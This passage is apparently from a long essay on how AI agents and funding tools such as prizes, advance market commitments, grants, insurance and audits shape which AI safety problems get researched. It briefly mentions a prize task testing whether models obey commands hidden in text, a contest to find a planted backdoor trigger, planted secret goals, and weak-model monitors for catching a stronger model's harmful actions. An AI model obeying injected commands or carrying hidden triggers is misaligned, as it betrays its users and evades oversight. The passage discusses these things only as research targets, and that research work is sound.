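AI systems might also help with neglected problems if they could tell which unscored projects were promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this ability by asking models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred.

An AI model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them from 1 to 5, with four people rating each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident about both and rated them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and for each one they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

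The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent of these answers, slightly better than guessing. The other 18 models' scores could be explained by chance. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the one who set the answer agreed with that answer an estimated 77 percent of the time. Both figures could easily be off by ten points, because there are few pairs and some proposals appear in as many as ten of them.

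The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When they weren't shown the question, they improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Better prompts might therefore close part of the gap with humans, but a funder could not safely let any of these models choose projects or prize winners.

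The human score of 77 percent is less impressive than it looks, because researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before discussion and filtering, which is close to chance. In their discussions, 23 percent of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21 percent from different views of importance, tractability and novelty. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, not whether the preferred project would have worked, so an agent might learn to score well simply by learning the tastes of ten people, all of them empirical researchers.

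Newer models also have trouble with work outside benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two that lead the group's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for employees.

### AI tools and the range of topics in science

Natural scientists have used AI tools for decades, so their papers offer a longer record of how AI use affects the choice of topics. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and checked its labels against those of human experts. The model classified about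 311,000 papers, or 0.75 percent, as using AI.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, but the advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers.

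To measure the range of topics, they used another model to place each paper in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63 percent shorter for batches of papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22 percent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper.

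The 4.63 percent is a difference between two groups of papers, not a decline in the range of topics that science as a whole covers. Because under 1 percent of papers used AI, its direct effect on science as a whole must have been small. Hao and colleagues accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

The study also provides evidence on the reason for the narrowing. Scientists used AI more on topics with more available data, but their use of it was almost unrelated to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact. This resembles the streetlight effect, with data in place of a benchmark. However, most of the tools in the study only analysed data. A modern agent can also run experiments and write up the results, so it might help create data where there is none.

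### Two predictions about cheap AI labour

One prediction is that cheap AI labour will pile onto scored problems. The other is that it will free people for the rest. In Acemoglu's model, either can happen. Suppose that agents double research productivity on scored problems and change nothing else. The ratio of people on scored problems to people on the rest then changes by a factor of:

2^((σ−1)/(1−δσ))

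Suppose 100 researchers start out evenly divided between scored and neglected problems, with path dependence δ at 0.3. The elasticity σ is high when progress on one kind of problem can substitute for progress on the other, and low when a safe system needs both. With σ at 1.5, 65 of the researchers end up on scored problems, compared with 40 when σ is 0.5. Scored problems see more progress in both cases, so the gap in progress can widen even while researchers move to neglected problems.

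Safety research has no market price that would fall and push researchers away from problems with benchmarks. Funders, employers and reviewers would instead have to give less credit for a better benchmark score once AI agents can produce one for a few hundred dollars.

Those who expect people to move to other work cite a shortage of researchers. Wen and colleagues say the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, expects that agents could take over tasks with a clear numerical result, leaving people to study threats, design new measures and interpret surprising results. Agents might also help indirectly with harder problems. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that automated experiments could improve the methods people use to evaluate research that has no simple score.

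But researchers with free time still need jobs, and the safety researcher Dan Braun writes in *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026) that job and funding incentives discourage work on ambitious problems. Someone who can produce ten benchmark papers a year with agents may find that more rewarding than one uncertain attempt at theory. Checking the agents' work also takes time. At first, researchers therefore seem more likely to crowd into popular topics, unless funders change what they reward.

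Paper counts would be a poor way to measure whether AI agents move researchers toward or away from scored problems. Suppose 80 of 100 researchers work on scored problems, and everyone writes one paper a year. Half of the 80 then move to unscored problems, while AI agents let the 40 who stay write ten a year each. The share of researchers on scored problems falls from 80 to 40 percent, but the share of papers on them rises from 80 to 87 percent.

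It would be better to follow people and budgets:

| Evidence | If AI labour piles onto scored problems | If it frees people for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who begin using agents | They stay on the same problems and publish more | They move to problems without a score |
| New jobs and grants | Most reward better benchmark results | More pay for theory, threat studies and new measures |
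| New benchmarks | Most cover familiar failures | More cover failures that had none |

Chen and colleagues' experiment may provide a natural test. They released their code and benchmarks, which made the ten failures easier to work on but no more important. An economist could compare the time people spend on those failures before and after August 2026 with the time they spend on similar failures that lack suitable benchmarks. The economist would also need to track which problems researchers move to, because someone who leaves sycophancy for another problem with a leaderboard is still not working on a neglected one.

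## Prizes, advance purchase commitments and other remedies

Funders can change what they reward by choosing between push and pull funding. Push funding, such as a grant or salary, comes before the research. Pull funding, such as a prize, comes only when someone delivers a result. Bryan and Williams describe a similar choice for governments, which can lower the cost of research or raise the revenue a successful inventor can expect.

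### When a prize works better than a grant

In the blog post *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that a prize works well when a funder knows the target but not how to reach it or who is most likely to do so. Judges also need an easy way to tell whether an entry has succeeded. Mathematics often meets this condition, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Policy research usually doesn't, because deciding whether a policy idea is good can be harder than thinking of it.

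A prize can cost less than grants when entrants know more than the funder about their own chances. Suppose ten teams could each attempt a problem at a cost of $1 million, and one of them will win. If all ten have the same chance, the prize must be at least $10 million to make entering worthwhile, and ten grants would cost the same. But suppose five of the teams privately know that their approach won't work. They might still apply for grants, but they would not spend their own money on the contest. The other five would each have a 20 percent chance, so a prize of $5 million would be enough.

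This assumes that every team can raise $1 million and is willing to lose it. Many academics and small non-profits can't raise that much, and a team that dislikes risk would want a larger prize. Delaney suggests combining grants and prizes, for instance with a small grant to begin the work and a prize for finishing it.

He also argues that donors gain by paying later if their investments are growing quickly. A reader of the post replied that this is true only if donors expect higher returns than entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, entrants will want a prize twice as large for waiting a year.

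Prizes also give competitors a reason to hide early results and failed attempts from each other, so several teams may repeat the same work. A large prize can draw people away from more important work, and if its rules are badly written, entrants will satisfy them without solving the problem.

### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The most famous prize is the £20,000 that the British government offered in 1714 for a way to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but waited until 1773 for part of the money, after a bitter dispute over the conditions. Khan warns in *Inventing Prizes* that such well-known cases can mislead. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) offers broader evidence from the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual contests for farm machinery.

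Between 1839 and 1939, inventors entered 15,032 machines and tools, and the Society made 1,986 awards, about one for every eight entries. It announced each year's prizes a year in advance and offered more and larger prizes for the types of machine that most needed improvement. Both money and medals attracted entries. The types of machine with prizes also had more patents, including more that their owners later paid to renew, which suggests those patents were valuable.

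This could simply mean that the Society offered prizes where invention was already flourishing. To check, Brunt and colleagues looked at the years from 1856 to 1872, when the Society followed a fixed three-year rotation: machines for tillage and drainage, then machines for growing and harvesting crops, then machines for preparing crops and animal feed. The Society had set the order in 1855, so it could not have timed a prize to match a sudden increase in good harvesters. The effects of cash prizes and gold medals were even larger in these years.

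Patenting by entrants peaked in the year of the show, but some inventors may have brought forward or delayed a patent to fit that year, which would make the effect of the prizes look larger than it was. Even so, the rotation is some of the best evidence that prizes can influence what inventors work on.

Brunt and colleagues also asked whether the prizes produced additional inventions or only drew inventors from other types of machine. In the 2011 paper, they conclude that such switching cannot explain the increase, but in the 2012 version they say that it explains part of it. A funder worried about orphaned problems would welcome some switching if the researchers came from crowded areas.

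Medals had a larger effect than money. The cash awards covered, on average, only about a third of the price of a winning machine, but a medal was excellent advertising. The gold medal attracted the most entries, and the Society awarded it only 13 times in the years studied. A safety prize might attract more researchers by having respected judges than by offering more money.

The Society's reputation depended on careful testing. Its engineers tested reapers on working farms at harvest time and used an instrument to measure the force needed to pull each plough. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a machine that could cut and bind corn because none of the entries worked well enough. They awarded it the next year to an improved machine. Testing cost about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, which was a major reason the Society later held fewer contests.

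Prizes did less for inventions that had a good market. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts, finds that people with commercially valuable inventions usually patented them and ignored the prizes. The Society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a patent and a prize. This weakness matters less for safety problems whose solutions nobody can sell, although researchers who can get well-paid jobs at AI companies may also ignore a modest prize.

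### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist, provided the product meets set conditions. Economists proposed it for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect countries that can't pay much for them. Companies also fear that once they have paid for the research and built a factory, buyers will force the price down. A subsidy that donors promise in advance reduces this fear.

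In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) review the largest test of the idea, which they helped design. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, launched the scheme in 2009. It covered 73 countries with incomes below a set limit, each of which could take part only after vaccinating 70 percent of its children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

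Companies competed for ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year received 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million. The company collected this as an extra $3.50 on each of its early doses until the money ran out, after about 64 million doses, or 21 percent of the 300 million it would supply over ten years. It would sell the rest at $3.50 or less.

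Tying the money to promised capacity was important because, with only a fixed subsidy per dose, a company with no competitors could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, just more slowly.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were using the vaccine, and companies were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018, nearly half of the children in the 73 countries were getting all three doses, a higher share than worldwide. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. But they don't know what would have happened without the commitment, so they can't attribute all of these gains to it.

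The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is much more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) argues that the scheme mostly subsidised two large companies. Gavi's final evaluation drew on interviews with 71 experts and compared the vaccine with three others.

| | Kremer and colleagues | MSF | Gavi's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials | No faster, since a vaccine had been on sale since 2000 | No evidence that new vaccines arrived sooner, but companies developed cheaper packaging |
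| Supply | Probably grew faster than for rotavirus vaccine, which had no commitment | Shortages delayed the vaccine in 23 countries | Grew, but with serious shortages in the first three or four years |
| Price | Far below prices elsewhere, though at least one company would probably have accepted less | Too high, with 82% of the fund going to Pfizer and GSK | Little competition on price |
| Uptake | Caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus vaccine | About 26 million children born without access because of shortages | Faster, though demand might have been high anyway |

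The three disagree about whether donors got good value, but they hardly disagree about research. None offers evidence that the commitment brought new vaccines to market sooner. Kremer and colleagues explain that we shouldn't expect it to, because when a product is nearly finished, the main task is to get companies to build enough factories. The comparison with rotavirus suggests that the scheme helped with this, although the comparison uses only one other vaccine. A summary of outside reviews in *Unjournal Evals* also recommends further checks on the estimates.

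The scheme is therefore good evidence that a commitment can help to produce and distribute an almost finished product, but not that it can draw scientists to a problem nobody knows how to solve. Finkelstein's study of vaccine policies also found an increase in clinical trials but no clear increase in earlier research.

According to Kremer and colleagues, a commitment for a more distant target might do more good, but near targets attract more political support. A company with a product almost ready has a strong reason to lobby for a subsidy, and politicians prefer results while they are still in office. AI companies could also lobby for commitments to buy filters or monitors they have already developed. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, some for quick successes and some for distant goals.

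### Prizes in AI safety

Safety researchers have run several contests, most of them small.

| Contest | What entrants had to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | New work on alignment | 99 entries over four rounds, 17 winners |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2022 | A way to train a model to report what it knows | 197 proposals, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, $274,000 in total |
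| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | A task that larger language models do worse | 99 submissions, 11 third prizes, no first or second prize |
| SafeBench | A new safety benchmark | Three prizes of $50,000 and five smaller ones from a fund of $250,000 |
| Jane Street contest | The hidden trigger in a model with a planted backdoor | A purse of $50,000 |

The contest on eliciting latent knowledge shows that a prize can work without a benchmark. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that ran it, had no test to confirm that a method worked. But for every method its researchers had thought of, they could describe a situation where a model trained that way would give a wrong answer despite having the information to give the right one. They could reject new proposals by finding similar counterexamples, and could pay for ideas that made progress without solving the problem.

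Several proposals contained ideas or objections that were new to the Center, and it was surprised by their number and quality. Most, however, explored approaches its researchers had already considered. The contest cost about $1,400 per proposal, which is expensive if the Center mainly got ideas it already had, but cheap if some of the entrants went on to work on the problem.

The Inverse Scaling Prize had a much clearer target. Larger language models are usually expected to do better, and the organisers wanted tasks on which they do worse, since these might reveal dangers that would grow with model size. One winning task asked a model to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", but larger models were more likely to write "fonder". Two years before the planted-instruction benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo, another winning task tested whether a model would obey a command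 hidden in text it was supposed to copy.

The organisers had up to $250,000 to award, including a grand prize of $100,000. According to *Inverse scaling prize second round winners*, they found no major problem of long-term importance that was robust enough to deserve the grand prize, and they gave only third prizes, worth $5,000 each. As *Inverse Scaling* explains, the tasks later helped to show that performance can fall as models grow and then rise again. GPT-4, for example, did well on one of the winning tasks. The judges were right to be cautious, because a clear target had produced real findings but some of them were about a temporary weakness.

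The AI Alignment Prize had the broadest aim, and its entries fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and then 10 in the next three, according to a short history on LessWrong. The history lists a lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time as the main obstacles. The Royal Agricultural Society, which had prestige, also found judging a burden.

The other four contests paid or offered about $630,000 between them, roughly the size of one average grant from the Alignment Project, so they are a poor guide to what a very large prize would do. In 2022 Rethink Priorities considered a prize of up to $1 billion in a preliminary study that took about 16 hours. Its central guess was that the prize would attract 175,000 hours of research. That is about $5,700 an hour for a $1 billion prize, or $570 an hour for a $100 million prize that attracted the same number of hours. By comparison, the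 human researchers in Chen and colleagues' contest earned $150 an hour.

A prize at those rates would be worthwhile only if it attracted exceptional people or produced a solution that nobody would otherwise find. The funder would keep the money if nobody won, but Rethink Priorities warned that an unclaimed prize could damage the field's reputation. Its main worry was that nobody had a question worth that much money. It wanted a question that most alignment researchers accept as important, that outsiders can understand and work on, and that has survived a sceptic's criticism.

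### Which safety problems suit a prize

Delaney reviews the main areas of AI safety and comes to similar conclusions about how well each can be specified.

| Area | How well a prize fits | Possible prize |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying how AI chips are used | Best | A device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them |
| AI control | Fairly well | A monitor, built from a weak model, that catches harmful actions by a stronger one within a fixed computing budget |
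| Interpretability | Well for some problems | Finding a trigger that the organisers have hidden in a model |
| Alignment | Poorly, except with a panel of judges | Best paper of the year, or a very large prize for solving alignment |
| AI policy | Poorly | None |

The Jane Street contest was easy to judge because the organisers had planted the backdoor and so knew the answer. Researchers can plant other hidden properties in the same way, such as a secret goal. But a method that finds a planted goal might miss one that developed on its own during training. Delaney also thinks interpretability may change direction so quickly that a prize for one approach could be out of date within a year.

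A prize for a control monitor would have a different problem now that AI agents can run experiments. If judges scored entries automatically, an entrant could let agents try hundreds of variations, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, and submit the highest-scoring one. This might produce a good monitor at low cost, but it would not require a prize to attract human researchers. The judges would also have to keep some tests secret to detect entries that scored well only by luck.

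Delaney's ranking gives little reason to expect that prizes will help neglected problems. Interpretability already has more published papers than any other safety area, and control has strong support from funders. The theoretical questions that Soares and Wentworth consider neglected belong to alignment, where Delaney doubts that anyone can describe what a solution would look like.

### Rewarding success that nobody can specify

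Researchers often leave a problem alone because they can't tell what would count as solving it, and a funder has to know that to set up a prize. Prizes and other pull funding therefore tend to work best on problems that already have many of the advantages that attract researchers, and more money alone can't fix the neglect of the others. There are several ways around this difficulty, each of which helps with some problems.

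A jury can recognise good work without a metric, but researchers can also win by impressing the judges. Bryan and Williams describe a study of grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health, who were better informed about projects close to their own work but also more biased. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Judges of AI safety research may do worse, because the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study at first agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

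Juries are safer for many modest awards than for a single very large one, because even a good jury would have to trade the risk of rejecting a real solution against the risk of paying for a wrong one. Suppose each of seven judges has an 80 percent chance of accepting a real solution and a 20 percent chance of accepting a convincing but wrong one, and they decide independently. If all seven must agree, they will almost never accept a wrong solution, but they will accept a real one only 21 percent of the time. If four votes are enough, they will accept 97 percent of real solutions and 3 percent of wrong ones. After 30 convincing but wrong entries, they would probably have paid for at least one.

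Retrospective awards give judges time to see which work mattered. The Royal Agricultural Society let its judges reward inventions that nobody had anticipated. In 1851 it gave a gold medal to Cyrus McCormick's American reaper, then offered a series of prizes for better harvesting machines. The retrospective award helped the Society identify a target that it could specify in the later prizes.

A reader of Delaney's post proposes a larger version for AI safety. Ten juries would judge each of ten years, one jury per year over the following decade. Each jury would award $10 million to whoever it decided had done most to make things go well in the year it was judging, for a total of $1 billion. A later jury could reward work that had looked unimportant at first.

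An award that comes years later is worth much less to the researcher now, though. A 10 percent chance of $10 million in ten years is worth only about $390,000 today to someone who could earn 10 percent a year on other investments, and less to someone who dislikes risk. Investors could pay researchers now in return for a share of any later award, but they would have to judge the research themselves. Also, if the research aims to prevent a catastrophe and none happens, the jury may not know whose work prevented it, or whether there was ever any danger.

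A prize for defining a measure addresses the cause of the difficulty more directly. The Center for AI Safety ran the SafeBench competition because it believes that metrics drive machine learning and that researchers therefore need metrics that track real progress on safety. If a good measure makes a problem easier to work on, as blood counts did for leukaemia, a $50,000 prize could influence far more research than it pays for. AI agents strengthen this case because they can make progress on a problem cheaply once someone has found a way to score it.

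Judges still have to decide whether a new measure is valid. A funder could therefore pay half the prize at once and the rest after two years, provided the measure had by then predicted something beyond its own scores, such as failures in real use or in tests by another team. This delay would have been useful in the Inverse Scaling Prize, where some trends reversed in larger models. It would help less with failures that appear only in much more capable systems.

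Partial prizes reward steps towards a solution. Delaney recommends them for intermediate results and promising failures, provided the winners share what they found. Sharing reduces duplicated work, and the earlier payments help entrants who can't afford to wait for the final prize. But to choose which steps to reward, a funder needs some idea of how the problem might be solved. Farm judges could test whether this year's reaper was better than last year's, and the Alignment Research Center could at least tell whether a proposal avoided a known objection. In agent foundations, however, researchers disagree about which results would count as steps.

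Prizes for measures and for well-founded objections seem more useful for orphaned problems than prizes for solutions, because judges can assess measures and objections now. The results may also make an ordinary prize possible later.

### A commitment to buy a safety device

An advance market commitment makes sense for a product that is easy to test and that someone would have to manufacture in quantity. Delaney suggests, for example, a device that data centres could add to their existing chips so that the chips could run finished AI models but not train new ones. Such devices could help show that governments were keeping to any agreement to limit training.

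The vaccine scheme suggests how to design the commitment. The amounts below are invented:

- Size: sponsors put $100 million into a fund and expect to need 100,000 devices.
- Test: the device must prevent training, slow ordinary use by no more than 5 percent, and withstand three months of attempts by independent experts to get around it.
- Capacity: a manufacturer that promises 40,000 devices gets 40 percent of the fund, paid as a $4,000 subsidy on each of its first 10,000.
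- Price: data centres pay no more than $1,000 for any device, including the remaining 30,000.
- Competition: the sponsors keep part of the fund for a second manufacturer.
- Expiry: the offer ends after eight years if no device passes.

The $1,000 from data centres saves the sponsors money and also tests whether buyers want the device. Kremer and colleagues note that this kind of test is useful for new products, because a product can meet its technical specification and still not be what anyone needs. If no data centre wanted the device even at a large discount, the sponsors would learn this without paying for 100,000 of them.

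Demand is also the plan's main weakness. Parents and health ministries wanted a vaccine, but few data centre operators would choose to make their chips less useful. Manufacturers would probably stay away unless a law or treaty was likely to require the device, or the sponsors guaranteed to buy a minimum number. Three months of testing without a successful attack is good evidence that the device can withstand an ordinary company, but a government determined to cheat could spend much longer trying to break it.

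An advance purchase commitment would speed up the development of a useful product, but it would not help with problems where researchers are still looking for the right question, because that work needs funding up front.

### Grants and journals for work without a score

A funder could reserve part of its budget for problems that have no accepted metric. Proposals to work on these problems would compete with each other instead of with proposals to raise a benchmark score by the end of the year. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution already does something like this for one organisation, but a reserved fund would be open to researchers with other ideas about what is neglected.

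Reserving money is easier than judging how to spend it, because the reviewers would lack a metric too. One answer is to fund people instead of projects. Bryan and Williams compare standard grants from the National Institutes of Health, which last three to five years and have specific aims, with those of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The institute, a charity, supports chosen scientists for five years, usually expects to renew their funding, and lets them change direction. The evidence Bryan and Williams review suggests that the institute's grants give scientists more freedom to pursue radical ideas. Funding people also favours those who already have a reputation.

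A survey of scientists who had received quick grants for Covid-19 research suggests that funding constraints affect what many of them study. 78 percent said that if money were no constraint they would work on different projects, and 44 percent said they would choose projects with less scientific consensus behind them. These shares are large, though the scientists may not do what they said they would.

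Grants can also achieve less than their size suggests. In one study that Bryan and Williams review, scientists who narrowly won a grant of about $1.7 million published only about 7 percent more over the next five years than those who narrowly missed one. Many of those who missed out probably found money elsewhere. A reserved fund should have a larger effect on problems that no other funder supports, but moving established scientists to a new topic would still be expensive.

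Funding is not enough if researchers can't publish the results. NeurIPS gave papers on datasets and benchmarks their own track, and a conference could do the same for work that explains a neglected threat, shows that a popular measure is invalid, or develops theory without an experiment. Separate reviewers could judge these papers by suitable standards. The track would need to be as prestigious as the main one, since a doctoral student gains little from a paper that employers regard as second-rate. It would also need to reject weak work, so that researchers couldn't use the lack of a metric to excuse a lack of evidence.

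### Companies as buyers of safety research

Prizes and grants depend on someone who wants to fund safety for its own sake. Companies will also pay for research that protects their profits, and laws can increase what they stand to lose. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this demand with one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it.

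His example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies can train the chatbot further with their own data, or pay the provider for a safer one. In the model, competition between the firms generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

The provider may spend too little. Its training helps every customer, but it has to bargain with each of them over fees and keeps only part of what the training is worth. Suppose that customers pay a flat fee and still do some safety training of their own. The amount of safety training the provider does, as a share of the amount that would maximise the industry's profit, is then:

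φ^(1/(1−ρ))

Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and ρ measures how well its general training carries over to customers' particular uses. If both are 0.5, the provider does only a quarter as much as it should. The customers make up the difference, so their products are just as safe, but the industry pays more for that safety. The customers would all gain by paying the provider to do more, but they don't reach that result when they bargain separately.

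In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce investment in safety, whether they apply to the provider or its customers. Larger fines and subsidies for safety work can increase it. Standards and fines also reduce profits, and rules that are too strict could drive the provider out of the market. These results assume that a regulator can enforce the rules perfectly.

More importantly, the model covers only failures that become rarer as companies collect more training data, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. It also has only one kind of safety, so it can't show how companies would divide their research among safety problems. But it suggests that customers mainly create demand for work on failures they notice and that hurt their business.

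Making companies pay for the harm they cause other people would give them a reason to fund research on preventing it, even if no customer asked. The effect weakens when the possible harm exceeds the company's value. A company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, whether a disaster costs $50 billion or $5 trillion.

Insurance might help with this problem. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that insurers have sometimes funded safety research and enforced safety codes, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. At other times they have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged superficial compliance. Insurance can also make accidents more likely, since an insured company has less reason to be careful.

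Trout argues that AI companies do too little safety research, partly because it has high initial costs and much of the benefit goes to competitors. He proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they jointly own. This insurer would gain from a safety method whichever company used it, so it would have a reason to pay for research that no single company wants to fund. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund his article.

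An insurer would still need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. It could use expert judgement, as insurers do for some other rare risks, but it could more easily offer a discount for passing a test than for developing a promising theory. Whether it funded neglected research would depend on how much its owners let it spend on work that would not quickly reduce claims.

Audit laws raise this problem most clearly. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. Auditors need evidence they can check and defend, so they are likely to focus on risks that have accepted tests. If a company's research budget is limited, preparing for the audit could take staff away from work on risks without tests, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model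 predicts for any reward tied to only part of a job.

The preference for frequent, minor failures also has a statistical basis, because lower failure rates take more tests to verify. An auditor who runs 3,000 independent tests without a failure can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 under the same conditions. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

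An audit can instead check whether a company follows its own safety plan. This covers risks that have no metric, but it doesn't show that the plan works. Audits might also increase demand for better measures, because auditors who have to sign a report each year would want tests they can trust and might pay researchers to develop them.

A law could reduce the bias by requiring each developer to list the serious risks for which it has no valid test and to report how much it spends on studying them. Some companies would relabel existing work as research on these risks. When China offered large tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold, about a quarter of the resulting increase in reported research was other spending relabelled as research, according to a study that Bryan and Williams cite, but the rest appears to have been real.
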